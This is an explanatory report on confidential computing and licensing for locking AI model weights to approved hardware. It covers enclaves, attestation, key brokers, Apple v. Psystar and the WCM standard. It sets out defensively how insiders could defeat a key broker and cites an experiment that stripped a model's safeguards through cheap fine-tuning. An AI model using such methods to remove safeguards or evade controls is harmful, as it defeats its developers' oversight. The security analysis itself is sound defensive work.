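# Tying AI Models to Particular Hardware: Effects on Auditing, Incident Response, Portability and Control

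## What it means to tie a model to particular hardware

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a readable copy and enough computing power can run it. A developer that wants to limit where its model runs can tie it to particular hardware: certain chips, one company's cloud, or a sealed environment inside a processor. Some of these hardware ties are only terms in a contract. Others are hardware locks, which enforce the limit by technical means, usually by keeping the file encrypted until a machine proves it is approved. The usual purpose is to prevent theft, but a tie also determines who can examine the model, switch it off, fix it or move it elsewhere, which matters to some people who never signed the contract.

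Suppose a bank wants a language model to read loan files and customers' letters. It owns a server with eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Dell (2025) announced servers of this kind, built around NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX B300. The model is closed, meaning the developer sells access to it but does not publish the model file. The bank will not send its loan files to the developer's cloud, and the developer refuses to put a readable copy of the model on the bank's server.

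The bank would ordinarily either call the model over the internet, which keeps the developer's secret but sends the bank's data off its premises, or install an openly published model, which keeps the data on site but means giving up the model it wanted. The chip maker NVIDIA promotes a third arrangement, in which the developer delivers the model encrypted and the bank's server can decrypt it only inside protected memory. NVIDIA also pitches this to customers who want predictable costs instead of metered fees.

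Companies have begun to sell this protection. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available with it in preview on Dell servers, and that models from SpaceXAI would follow. On October 21, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched a version called Confidential Bare Metal for dedicated servers in outside clouds and in companies' own data centres. As NVIDIA describes it, the model's owner operates and verifies the environment, so a bank that used this version in its own data centre would house a machine that the model's owner runs.

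### The parties and what each fears

The developer owns the model, the operator runs the machines and the customer uses the outputs. In the example, the bank is both operator and customer, though it could hire a contractor to run the server.

The developer fears a leak. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 writes that whoever obtains the model can run it without restrictions, strip out its safety measures and retrain it for harmful purposes, at a trivial cost compared with the original training. Even if the bank's directors are honest, the developer has to worry about a system administrator with a grudge, an intruder using that administrator's password or, in some countries, an employee whom a government can compel. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that the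 owner of a dangerous model may want to keep it unreadable even to its own staff from the start of training.

As a customer, the bank fears that its records will reach the developer or an outside contractor. It also has reason to fear dependence, since a model that needs the developer's permission to start can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the bank. As the operator, the bank worries about running software it cannot inspect. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists this among the mutual suspicions, since the workload might contain malicious code or try to break out into the rest of the operator's systems.

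Three more parties have less direct contact with the machine. The chip maker vouches for the hardware, and a leak of its secret keys could undermine every lock that relies on them. An auditor examines the model on someone else's behalf, perhaps for unfair lending decisions or dangerous abilities. The copy the auditor tests may not be the copy in use, or the auditor may see only the model's answers when the job requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. A regulator, here a banking supervisor or an AI authority, wants to investigate failures and have the model stopped if necessary.

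The industry's designs make little provision for outside auditors and regulators. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each of seven parties controls and what the others trust it to do, including the application developer and the end user. Auditors and regulators are not among the seven. The document mentions outside audits only as something that high-assurance deployments may call for. This omission is understandable in a design meant to let two companies do business, but it means that someone has to deliberately add access for outsiders.

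### Why an ordinary server exposes the weights

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the largest models of mid-2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Running the model, which engineers call inference, mostly means multiplying by these weights. If *x* is a list of numbers representing a piece of the bank's text and *W* is a table of weights, a typical step computes *y = Wx*, applies a simple function to the result and passes it on to the next step. The processor needs the actual entries of *W* to compute *Wx*.

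Encryption at rest protects the weights on a disk, and encryption in transit protects them on a network, but neither protects them while they are being used in computation. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on numbers that stay encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed.

On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights sit in working memory, which whoever controls the machine can read. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on one protective technology, explains that in a cloud the hypervisor can usually read and write everything in its guests' memory. The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, the guests. The bank's administrators would have the same power over the bank's server. They could copy the weights out of memory, or find the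 decryption key there and use it on the file. Background checks and access logs make this less likely, but they don't remove the administrators' ability to do it.

Once a readable copy of a model's weights leaks, the developer cannot get it back. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the developer sues, a court can order deletion, but nobody can check that every copy is gone, and a copy runs without contacting the developer. Changing a leaked password stops the old one from working, but training a new model does not disable the leaked one. A lock on the weights therefore has to prevent readable copies from leaking, because it cannot stop anyone from using them afterwards.

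### Enclaves, measurements and attestation

Confidential computing tries to close the gap by running the workload inside an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter its memory. In the AMD design that Asad and colleagues explain, a small security processor on the chip generates a separate encryption key for each protected virtual machine, and the hypervisor never holds that key. Ordinary debugging tools do not work inside an enclave. The protection has to cover the GPUs too, because an enclave on the main processor alone would leave the weights readable in GPU memory. NVIDIA's H100, which shipped with this protection in 2023, was the first GPU to offer it, according to elsiejang1.

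An enclave is useful to the developer only if the developer can check remotely what is running in it. This check starts with a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software. AMD's security processor computes the hash piece by piece as the software loads, and changing any byte of the software changes the hash.

A measurement covers only what the machine loads at the start, not anything that arrives later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program in the enclave be a generic loader that can accept any model, so a measurement of the loader does not by itself identify the weights it loads. Designers can choose to add information that identifies the weights, for instance by putting a hash of a further statement in the signed report.

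A measurement also doesn't show that the software is any good. Asad and colleagues describe it as "identity, not behavior". If the developer's program contained a hidden routine that copied out the bank's loan files, its fingerprint would still be valid. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the program's source code and confirm that the running version matches it. NVIDIA argues in its guide that, in practice, the parties can instead agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted review of each other's code. It makes an exception for high-assurance deployments, especially where code handles customers' data, and a bank's loan files seem to fit that exception.

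In attestation, the hardware signs a short report of which hardware and software are running. The recipient checks the signature and compares the measurement in the report with the value it expects. The bank's server sends its report to a key broker, a service that releases the key to the weights only if the report passes both checks.

The signature can be trusted because of a root of trust in the hardware. AMD fuses secrets into each processor during manufacture, and the processor derives its signing key from them. AMD certifies that key through a chain of certificates that ends in a root key, which AMD guards. NVIDIA's GPUs supply their own evidence, so the developer may be relying on two chip makers. Asad and colleagues write that this kind of deployment replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one". That concentration is risky, since researchers have already extracted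 the root secret from one older generation of AMD chips.

Asad and colleagues note that the design also trusts whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically, for example by tapping the connection between processor and memory. In a public cloud, the host is a large company with a business to protect. The assumption is weaker in the bank example, because the bank houses the machine and is also the party that the developer wants to keep out.

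### Questions to ask of any tie

Tying a model to particular hardware divides up the powers over it. The table shows who holds each power for the bank's server, assuming the bank runs the machine and the developer controls the key broker.

| Question | On the bank's locked server |
|---|---|
| Who can run the model? | The bank, for as long as the key broker will release the key |
| Who can inspect it? | The bank sees inputs and outputs. The developer can study its own copy but not the bank's use of it. An auditor sees whatever the software in the enclave allows |
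| Who can stop it? | The bank, at once, by cutting the power. The developer, by refusing the key the next time the model loads |
| Who can repair it? | The developer, by supplying new weights or software and approving the new measurement |
| Who can move it? | The bank and the developer together: the bank needs a second suitable machine and the developer has to approve it |
| Whom must each party trust? | The developer: the chip makers, and the bank not to tamper physically. The bank: the chip makers, the developer's software and the key broker. An outsider: all of these, unless someone arranges independent access |

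The bank can always stop the model, because enclaves do not prevent the operator from powering off the machine, as NVIDIA acknowledges. But the bank cannot guarantee that the model keeps running, because the model depends on the key broker. The bank accepts this limitation to get a model that it could not otherwise have on its own premises. Other arrangements divide these powers differently. A bank that ran an openly published model could inspect, alter and move it without asking anybody, and the model's developer could not stop it.

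### Model locks and chip locks

The locks described so far confine a model's weights to approved hardware but don't restrict the hardware itself. If the developer cuts off the bank's access to the model, the eight GPUs still work, and the bank can install another model the same afternoon.

A lock on a chip limits what the hardware can do, whichever model it runs. For instance, a chip might need a chip licence, a signed permit that expires, to run at full power. If the bank's licence lapsed, everything on the server would slow down or stop, including models whose developers had no dispute with the bank. Such a lock is a hardware-enabled mechanism, the general term for a function built into or attached to AI chips to verify or enforce a rule about their use.

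People confuse model locks with chip licences partly because both depend on secrets in the chip and on digital signatures. With a model lock, the chip signs a report and the developer's broker decides whether to send a key. A chip licence reverses the direction of proof, because an outside authority signs a permit and the chip checks it before doing the work.

The two locks also fail differently. If a thief gets a readable copy of the bank's model, the model lock no longer protects that copy, and the thief can run it on any suitable machine. A chip lock could still hinder the thief if the thief's chips had one and the authority refused to license them. If someone steals the server instead, the model lock may still protect the weights, because the disks contain only encrypted copies, but the thief has eight working GPUs unless they have a chip lock. A model lock would therefore do little for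 a government worried about who is accumulating computing power. A developer worried about its weights would get little from a chip lock on the bank's server, because an administrator with a valid chip licence could still copy them out of unprotected memory.

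## Choosing between a licence term, a single cloud and a technical lock

Instead of using the enclave, the developer in the bank example could give the bank a readable copy of the weights under a contract naming the server they may run on, serve the model from one company's cloud, or publish the weights. The table compares all four options from the developer's side.

| Option | What enforces it | What a breach looks like | How the developer might notice | Remedy |
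|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence term naming permitted hardware | Contract law, plus copyright or trade-secret law where they apply | The customer runs the weights on other machines or passes on a copy | An audit, a whistleblower, or the customer advertising what it has done | Ending the licence, damages, a court order to stop and delete |
| Serving from one cloud only | The customer never receives the weights. Access controls and a contract restrain the cloud company | An intruder or a cloud employee copies the weights, or someone uses a stolen customer account | Access logs and unusual traffic | Closing the account at once. Nothing recovers copied weights |
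| Encrypted weights in the customer's enclave | The chip's isolation and the key broker, usually with a contract as well | Someone extracts the weights or the key, or deceives the broker with a false attestation | The broker sees failed attestations. A successful extraction may leave no trace | Refusing further keys, and suing. Neither disables a readable copy |
| Open weights with no tie | Nothing | None, since any hardware will do | There is nothing to notice | None. The developer cannot recall the weights |

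### Hardware terms in real licences

The clearest current example of a hardware term in AI is in the licence for CUDA, the toolkit programmers use to write code for NVIDIA's GPUs. Under NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), they may use it to develop applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". They also may not reverse engineer the toolkit's output to translate it for another maker's chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*, this ban appears in the licence text included with CUDA 11.6 and later versions, but not with 11.4 or 11.5. The outlet said NVIDIA was apparently targeting ZLUDA, a project for running CUDA programs on other companies' GPUs, and some Chinese GPU makers.

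NVIDIA enforces its terms in ways typical of a licence. A user who breaks a term has 30 days after notice to fix the breach, or no time if it violates NVIDIA's intellectual property. When the agreement ends, the user must destroy every copy and, if NVIDIA asks, certify this in writing. Users must also give NVIDIA information to verify their compliance. All of this depends on users answering honestly. Even a user who keeps every term could lose the licence, because NVIDIA can also end the agreement if it decides to leave a country or no longer finds the toolkit commercially viable.

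No widely used model licence appears to name permitted chips in this way, probably because developers who publish weights want them to run widely, while developers who keep weights secret rarely give anyone a readable copy. The closest court case on such a term concerns an operating system.

### Apple v. Psystar

Apple allows its Mac OS X operating system to run only on Apple computers. In 2008 a small manufacturer, Psystar, began selling its own computers with Mac OS X installed. Judge Schroeder's opinion in *Apple Inc. v. Psystar Corp* (2011) describes how Psystar bought a copy, installed it on a Mac Mini, moved an image of it to a non-Apple machine and added its own start-up software. Psystar then copied the result onto every computer it sold. It included an unopened Mac OS X disc with each computer so that it could say it had paid for every copy.

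Apple sued Psystar in July 2008 and won in the trial court in November 2009. On appeal, Psystar did not contest that it had infringed Apple's copyright. It argued instead that the court should refuse to enforce the copyright because Apple was misusing it to control which computer a buyer uses, something copyright does not cover.

This defence comes from patent law. In 1942 the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a patent on a salt-tablet machine because its owner required licensees to use only the owner's unpatented tablets. Courts began applying the same idea to copyright in 1990. If the defence succeeds, the owner keeps the copyright but can't enforce it until the misuse stops, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.25 Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Copyright Misuse*.

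Psystar also relied on the first sale doctrine, which lets the owner of a copy resell it without the copyright holder's permission. It argued that Apple had no say over what it did with discs it had bought. The appeals court held that buyers owned the disc but only licensed the software. Apple's terms met the court's test, taken from an earlier case, because they called the deal a licence, significantly restricted transfer and imposed notable limits on use.

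On misuse, the court held that a software licence may reasonably restrict use as long as it does not prevent the development of competing products. Apple had left Psystar free to build computers and write its own operating system for them. The court contrasted this with a case in which the American Medical Association committed misuse by licensing its medical billing codes to a government agency on condition that the agency use no competing system.

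Psystar's best precedent was *Alcatel v. DGI*, a 1999 decision by a different appeals court. A maker of telephone switches had limited its software to its own hardware, in wording much like Apple's. A rival could not develop compatible expansion cards without copying the software to test them, so the restriction kept competing cards off the market, and the court found copyright misuse. Schroeder saw no such effect in Apple's case. Eric Goldman's blog (2011) criticised the Apple ruling for considering only the licence's express terms, and not whether they held back rival operating systems in practice. The law professor Randal Picker (2011) wrote of copyright misuse that "we still don't know exactly what to make of this doctrine".

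Apple had a technical lock too. Mac OS X used decryption keys stored in Apple's hardware to unlock encrypted files. Psystar got past the lock with decryption software, but the lock gave Apple a second legal claim, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law against breaking such locks. The trial court upheld that claim and ordered Psystar to stop, and the appeals court left the order in place. So a developer might add even a mediocre lock to a licence to gain the extra claim.

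### How far the ruling reaches model weights

The ruling helps developers somewhat, but it rests on a copyright that nobody disputed. Weights are produced by automated training, and US copyright protects works by human authors, so it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, the developer cannot sue for infringement as Apple did. The DMCA claim would also be in doubt, because that law protects locks on copyrighted works. The developer would have to rely on the contract and on trade-secret law. A defendant could not use the misuse defence, which applies only to infringement claims, although competition law could still apply.

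Another difference is that Apple made both the software and the computer. One of the court's main reasons was that Apple wanted its system used on the machines it was designed for. Google is in a similar position when it runs its Gemini models on its own TPU chips. A developer that named NVIDIA's GPUs in its licence would be steering customers towards another company's product and would need some other reason for the restriction, such as security.

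The licence's other restrictions matter too. If the developer also barred the bank from running competitors' models, the terms would start to resemble the medical association's. NVIDIA's translation ban is a harder case. A rival chip maker could argue that the ban is closer to *Alcatel* because it obstructs people trying to make competing chips useful. NVIDIA could answer, as Apple did, that rivals may write their own software. *Psystar* does not settle that argument, and it binds only the federal courts in the western states of the Ninth Circuit, so a court in Texas would start from *Alcatel* instead.

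### When a licence is enough

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it does not bind a thief. Trade-secret law does, but the developer first has to discover the theft, identify the thief and find a court with power over them. None of this is easy when the stolen model runs on a private machine, whereas Psystar was caught because it advertised.

A licence may be unenforceable against a customer abroad, even one who has signed it. NVIDIA's licence requires disputes to be heard in the courts of Santa Clara County, California, but lets NVIDIA seek an urgent order in any jurisdiction. A foreign court still has to be willing to grant one. If the customer has no assets in a cooperative country, or if its own government wants the weights, the contract offers very little protection.

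A licence term can deter the bank. Let *G* be what the bank would gain by breaking the term, *L* what it would lose if caught and made to pay, and *p* the chance of that happening. A bank that cares only about money will comply if *p* × *L* is larger than *G*. Suppose it could save $3 million by running the model on spare servers that the licence doesn't permit, and that exposure would cost it $300 million in damages, lost contracts and trouble with its banking supervisor. Any chance of exposure above 1 per cent is then enough to deter it, and the real chance may well be higher, because large firms have auditors and employees who might report a breach. The term does little to deter a thief whom no court can reach, because *p* is close to zero.

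But the calculation applies to the bank as an institution. An administrator who sells a copy of the weights keeps the money and risks a job and perhaps a prison sentence, while the bank bears most of the $300 million. A licence restrains the administrator only through the bank's supervision. The bank may be able to pay for what the developer lost if the model is an ordinary commercial product. The case for a technical lock is much stronger if the model could help people carry out serious attacks, because paying the developer does nothing for the victims.

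### Single-cloud arrangements in late 2026

A developer that serves its model only from a cloud avoids most of these problems with customers, because they never hold the weights. It could use a single cloud company, as OpenAI largely did until recently. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* describes the change as ending Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI may now serve customers on any cloud, although its products will normally ship first on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

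OpenAI moved quickly to offer its models through Amazon and Google. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 became generally available on Amazon's Bedrock service on June 1, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed on September 8, according to Amazon's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). On October 21, OpenAI and Google announced that Google Cloud would sell OpenAI's models too, and *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) reported that general availability would follow within weeks. The Google offering began as an invite-only preview that customers could not use for production work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). In an interview published on November 20, an OpenAI executive said the company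 was "just starting" with Google (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive 'Scale'*).

Anthropic has had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft since November 2025, as elsiejang1 notes. Its Claude models became generally available on Azure in June 2026, running on NVIDIA's GB300 chips, according to *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure* (Mujtaba, 2026). Google's closed Gemini models do not appear to be on sale through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, so of the three developers' models they come closest to being tied to a single cloud. But the preview on Dell servers runs Gemini outside Google's own data centres.

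Developers spread their models across several clouds for commercial reasons. An analyst told Fried that many Google Cloud customers want OpenAI's models without moving their data, and large companies have often already committed budgets to one cloud. Spreading the models weakens security, or at least makes it harder to keep uniform, because the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. In elsiejang1's survey of the chips that American developers use, only NVIDIA's seemed to have confidential computing built into the accelerator. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips did not seem to, so a developer using them has to rely more on the cloud company's other controls.

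A customer also has to ask who runs the model, because the name of the cloud isn't enough to tell. Since October 23, Google Cloud has offered two versions of Claude, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google, as Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*.

### Open weights, and attempts to keep some control over them

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all control over the hardware it runs on. Google published the weights of Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Amazon, a competitor, now serves the model from a cloud region in Germany, according to *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026).

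Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access can backfire by making countries without large data centres dependent on a few foreign clouds and pushing some users to services that nobody supervises. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. That survey was about public chatbots, so it shows that employees evade bans but doesn't establish that restricting access to model weights has the same effect. He is more persuasive on safety training. He cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a closed OpenAI model's safeguards by retraining it on ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own service. Keeping weights in the cloud therefore doesn't protect the safeguards if customers can retrain the model there. But the developer can watch for such retraining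 and withdraw the service, which it can't do with published weights. Gomes accepts that open weights also let people remove safeguards and run models unsupervised.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a middle option, named for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Anyone could download the model and run it on their own hardware, but it would work properly only with the owner's permission for each use. Suppose the bank wants to process an input *x*. It computes a short code *h(x)* and sends only that code to the owner, so the loan file can stay in the building. If the owner approves, it uses its secret key *k* to make a token, *p* = σ(*h(x)*, *k*), and the bank feeds *x* and *p* into the model together. The answer should be almost identical to the original model's if the token is valid, and noticeably worse if it isn't.

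The simplest design puts a check in front of the model that returns nothing if the token is invalid. But the bank holds the file, so it could edit the program and delete the check. Cheng and colleagues want the check so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it is about as hard as retraining the model. They prove that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of program scrambling, exists for the models in question.

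They also prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the answers themselves are enough to learn from. Under simplifying assumptions, an attacker can learn a copy with average squared error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of authorised answers *N* satisfies

*N* ≥ *C* (*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

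where *d* measures the complexity of the class of models and *C* is a constant. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The formula ignores the computing time the attacker needs, which for a large model could be the bigger obstacle. Still, it gives the owner a reason to limit how many tokens it issues.

The version Cheng and colleagues built, OML 1.0, is more modest. The owner trains the model to give distinctive answers to secret prompts, which act as fingerprints. If the owner later finds a service that gives those answers but hasn't paid, it can penalise the operator, for example by taking a deposit. They call this "next-day security". It might work against a company selling public access to a model, but it would be little use against someone running a stolen copy in private, because the owner couldn't send the secret prompts.

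### The bank's choice

As long as the bank keeps its loan files on site and the developer keeps its weights secret, the bank can use either the enclave, along with a contract, or a different model with open weights.

The answer could change if the bank's objection to the cloud is narrower than it sounds. If the bank mainly worries about the developer keeping its records, a new arrangement may be enough. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced that the company would keep the data it needs to detect misuse in cloud storage that the customer controls, phased in from the autumn. If the worry is about foreign jurisdictions, the bank could look for a service like Amazon's German one, which handles every Gemma 4 request inside that region. If files may not leave the building, neither option helps. The bank might then ask about the offer Wheatley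 (2026) describes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, and about who would hold the keys.

For the developer, the most important fact is how much damage a leak would do. If competitors have already matched an older model, the developer might reasonably give a large domestic bank a readable copy under a licence with audit rights, which would save both of them the trouble of an enclave. This would be much less wise with the developer's most capable model, or with a bank in a country whose courts or government the developer could not rely on. A bank that could not tolerate the model failing to start because the developer had withheld a key should consider open weights, even if the open model is somewhat worse at reading loan files.

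## Releasing model weights only to an approved enclave

If the bank and the developer choose the enclave, they need a procedure that delivers the decryption key to one approved program and nobody else, not even the bank's own administrators. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for such a procedure. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes its preview specification, Python toolkit and public tests. The article quotes Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, as saying that today's products protect the customer from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer".

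### Encrypting the weights and approving a program

The developer first encrypts the weights, commonly with two keys. One key encrypts the large file, and the second encrypts the first key and stays inside a key management system. The bank can then keep the encrypted file on ordinary disks. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes packing the file in a container image, the format companies already use to distribute software to servers, though this was development work and not a supported product.

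Encrypting one copy of the weights doesn't protect the others. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup may defeat the purpose of the enclave. For the most dangerous models, they suggest destroying the unencrypted originals once the encrypted version is ready, or training the models inside an enclave from the start.

Next, the developer chooses the serving program, which will load the weights and answer the bank's requests, and records its measurement. A generic loader's measurement does not identify the model it loads, so WCM uses a manifest that identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements and specifies the evidence the hardware must supply. Siddique's Agentic AI Foundation article, *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, explains that the manifest is signed by both the builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker. Because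 both signatures are required, neither can change the terms alone.

The WCM broker also stores the identity of the genuine manifest in advance. If it instead took its rules from whatever manifest came with a request, the bank could create two signing keys, pose as both builder and custodian, and approve a program that copies the weights to a disk. Both signatures would be valid.

Mistakes in approving the program are especially serious because the later steps check only that the machine is running the approved program. If an engineer leaves in a debugging command that writes the program's memory to a file, the broker will still release the key, and anyone who knows the command can take the weights. Siddique writes, "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function." Somebody therefore has to search the program for ways to export weights or keys before the developer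 records its measurement.

### Starting the enclave and answering the challenge

The bank's staff set up the firmware, switch the GPUs into confidential mode and start the program. The processor measures the program as it loads. The same program might run just as well in an ordinary virtual machine, where the hypervisor could read the key as soon as it arrived. The broker therefore needs proof of the environment as well as the software.

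The measurement has to cover the program that will receive the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a problem the company had with Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Each enclave held all the programs on one machine. The chip measured the enclave at launch, before anyone knew which programs would run there, so every program inside had the same attestation. A broker relying on that alone would have let any program fetch another's keys.

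Confidential AI had to give each program its own identity, covering both its code and its start-up options. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Kubernetes design instead describes running each pod, the unit that Kubernetes manages, in its own small confidential virtual machine.

Once the program is running, it asks the broker for the key. The broker replies with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once, and the chip includes this number in the report it signs. Without this number, the bank could save a report from a morning when the approved program was running, replace the program, and send the saved report that afternoon, and the broker could not tell that it was old.

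The broker also needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. If it checked only the CPU, the program might pass decrypted weights to a GPU that had its protection switched off. Checking only the GPU is also insufficient because, according to Intel's documentation for its Trust Authority attestation service, a protected GPU relies on the CPU's enclave to establish trust in it and to manage the data passing between them. WCM requires GPU evidence only if the manifest does, so a developer who left out that requirement would weaken the lock while still complying with the standard.

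### Checking the evidence and sealing the key

The broker follows the certificates behind each signature back to the chip maker. Otherwise, anyone could forge a report and sign it with their own key. The broker also compares the measurement with the manifest and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists other grounds for refusal, including unexpected firmware, disabled security features and a GPU in an unapproved state.

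The broker also checks whether the certificates and other material it relies on have been revoked. Without this check, it would keep trusting a chip even after the maker learned that attackers had the chip's signing key. But revocation helps only after someone notices the problem. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key, for instance by a physical attack.

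Even if every check succeeds, the key could still go to the wrong machine. Suppose the bank runs the approved program on one server and uses a second, unprotected server to request the key. The second server forwards the challenge to the first and returns the first server's report. The report is genuine and fresh, so a broker that sent the key back over the connection would give it to the unprotected server.

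WCM prevents this by having the enclave create a temporary pair of keys. The private key stays in the enclave, and the public key, *P*, goes into the report along with the challenge *c* and the measurement *m*. In simplified form, the chip sends

*R* = Sign(*c*, *m*, *P*)

and the broker returns the model key *K* in encrypted form:

*E* = Encrypt(*P*, *K*)

Only the enclave has the private key that opens *E*, so the unprotected server can pass both messages along but can't read *K*. If the server put its own public key in the report, the chip's signature would no longer match. After opening *E*, the enclave uses *K* to decrypt the weights in protected memory and begins taking requests.

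### Renewing the authorisation or wiping the key

After that, the program could run for months without contacting the broker again. If the developer found a flaw in the program or fell out with the bank, refusing further keys would have no effect until the server next had to load the model.

WCM therefore uses authorisation that expires. The program must stop serving and wipe its key if it does not renew the authorisation within a set period. The length of that period matters a great deal in an emergency and when the connection to the broker fails.

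This depends on the serving program working correctly. The program needs a clock it can trust, since a bank that could slow the clock could delay the deadline. Siddique also cautions that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key has been erased from the machine's memory. Erasing the key also leaves the decrypted weights on the GPUs, so the program has to erase those too.

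### What OPAQUE has tested

OPAQUE supplies an example that anyone can run. The example creates a manifest, signs it as builder and as custodian, and stores the manifest's identity at the broker. It then makes two requests, each with a new challenge. In Siddique's run, the broker issued a key for the request with the approved measurement. It refused the other request, whose measurement represented a modified serving program, because that measurement was not on the approved list.

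The example shows that one changed measurement is enough to cause a refusal, but it contains no enclave and no model. The broker and the program run in a single ordinary Python process, the attestation is synthetic, and the key is a placeholder.

The test suite has the same limitation. Its 91 cases, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the rules that apply while the model runs, and the records linking a model to versions derived from it. The reference software passed all 91. But the CPU tests use synthetic certificates in place of the chip makers' real ones, and the suite does not verify GPU signatures, so a mistake in the code that checks a real GPU's evidence could go unnoticed. Siddique calls the result a self-test, not an independent certification.

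OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100, and separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted on Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. These runs are better evidence that the procedure works, though they were reported by the company promoting the standard, and the list does not include a newer Blackwell GPU like those in the bank's server. The company also reports that two independent builds of its toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. That should help anyone confirm that a copy of the toolkit matches its source code, but it does not test the hardware. The bank and the developer would still need to test the actual server.

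### Who holds the keys

Whoever controls the key broker can release the weights without attacking any chip. In NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the model's developer runs the services that check attestations and release keys, or hires someone else to run them. The keys are stored in a key management system on the customer's premises, under the developer's policy. The bank would therefore house both the server and the key system, and the developer would have to be sure that the bank's staff could not administer the key system. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers the design does not cover.

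Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to host the key system. The most convenient is the cloud company's own key service, which may already be able to check an enclave's attestation. But an intruder who took over the developer's cloud administrator account could edit the policy to grant themselves access, then decrypt the weights without compromising the enclave.

The developer could instead run a key system on its own machine. A cloud administrator could no longer rewrite the policy, but the developer would have to build the system securely, protect its network connection and write code that checks attestations correctly. An error in that code could release the key to the wrong program.

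The strictest option is to generate the key inside the enclave and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires this at its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. This design is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage. The key system may then have to keep its secrets in encrypted memory and never switch off, and a power cut could destroy the only copy of the key.

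Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every use of the keys logged, wherever the keys are kept. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key system offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. This would suit a server that loads its model once a month better than one whose authorisation has to be renewed every hour.

### Who reviews the serving program

The two designs differ more over the program's source code, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit. In NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design for virtual machines, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and source code, and also builds and signs the program.

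Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that reading the source code is not enough, because if the developer builds the program alone, the bank can't know whether the finished version contains something extra. Their preferred remedy appears to be a reproducible build, which produces the same file whenever anyone runs it on the same source. The bank could build its own copy, compare it with the developer's and then discard its own. If that is impossible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source, or an independent body can build the program and vouch for it.

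The tools that build the program need protection as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk that showed that an enclave's build tools came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced the tools and put malicious code into every enclave built with them. The two companies recommend including as little outside software in the enclave as possible.

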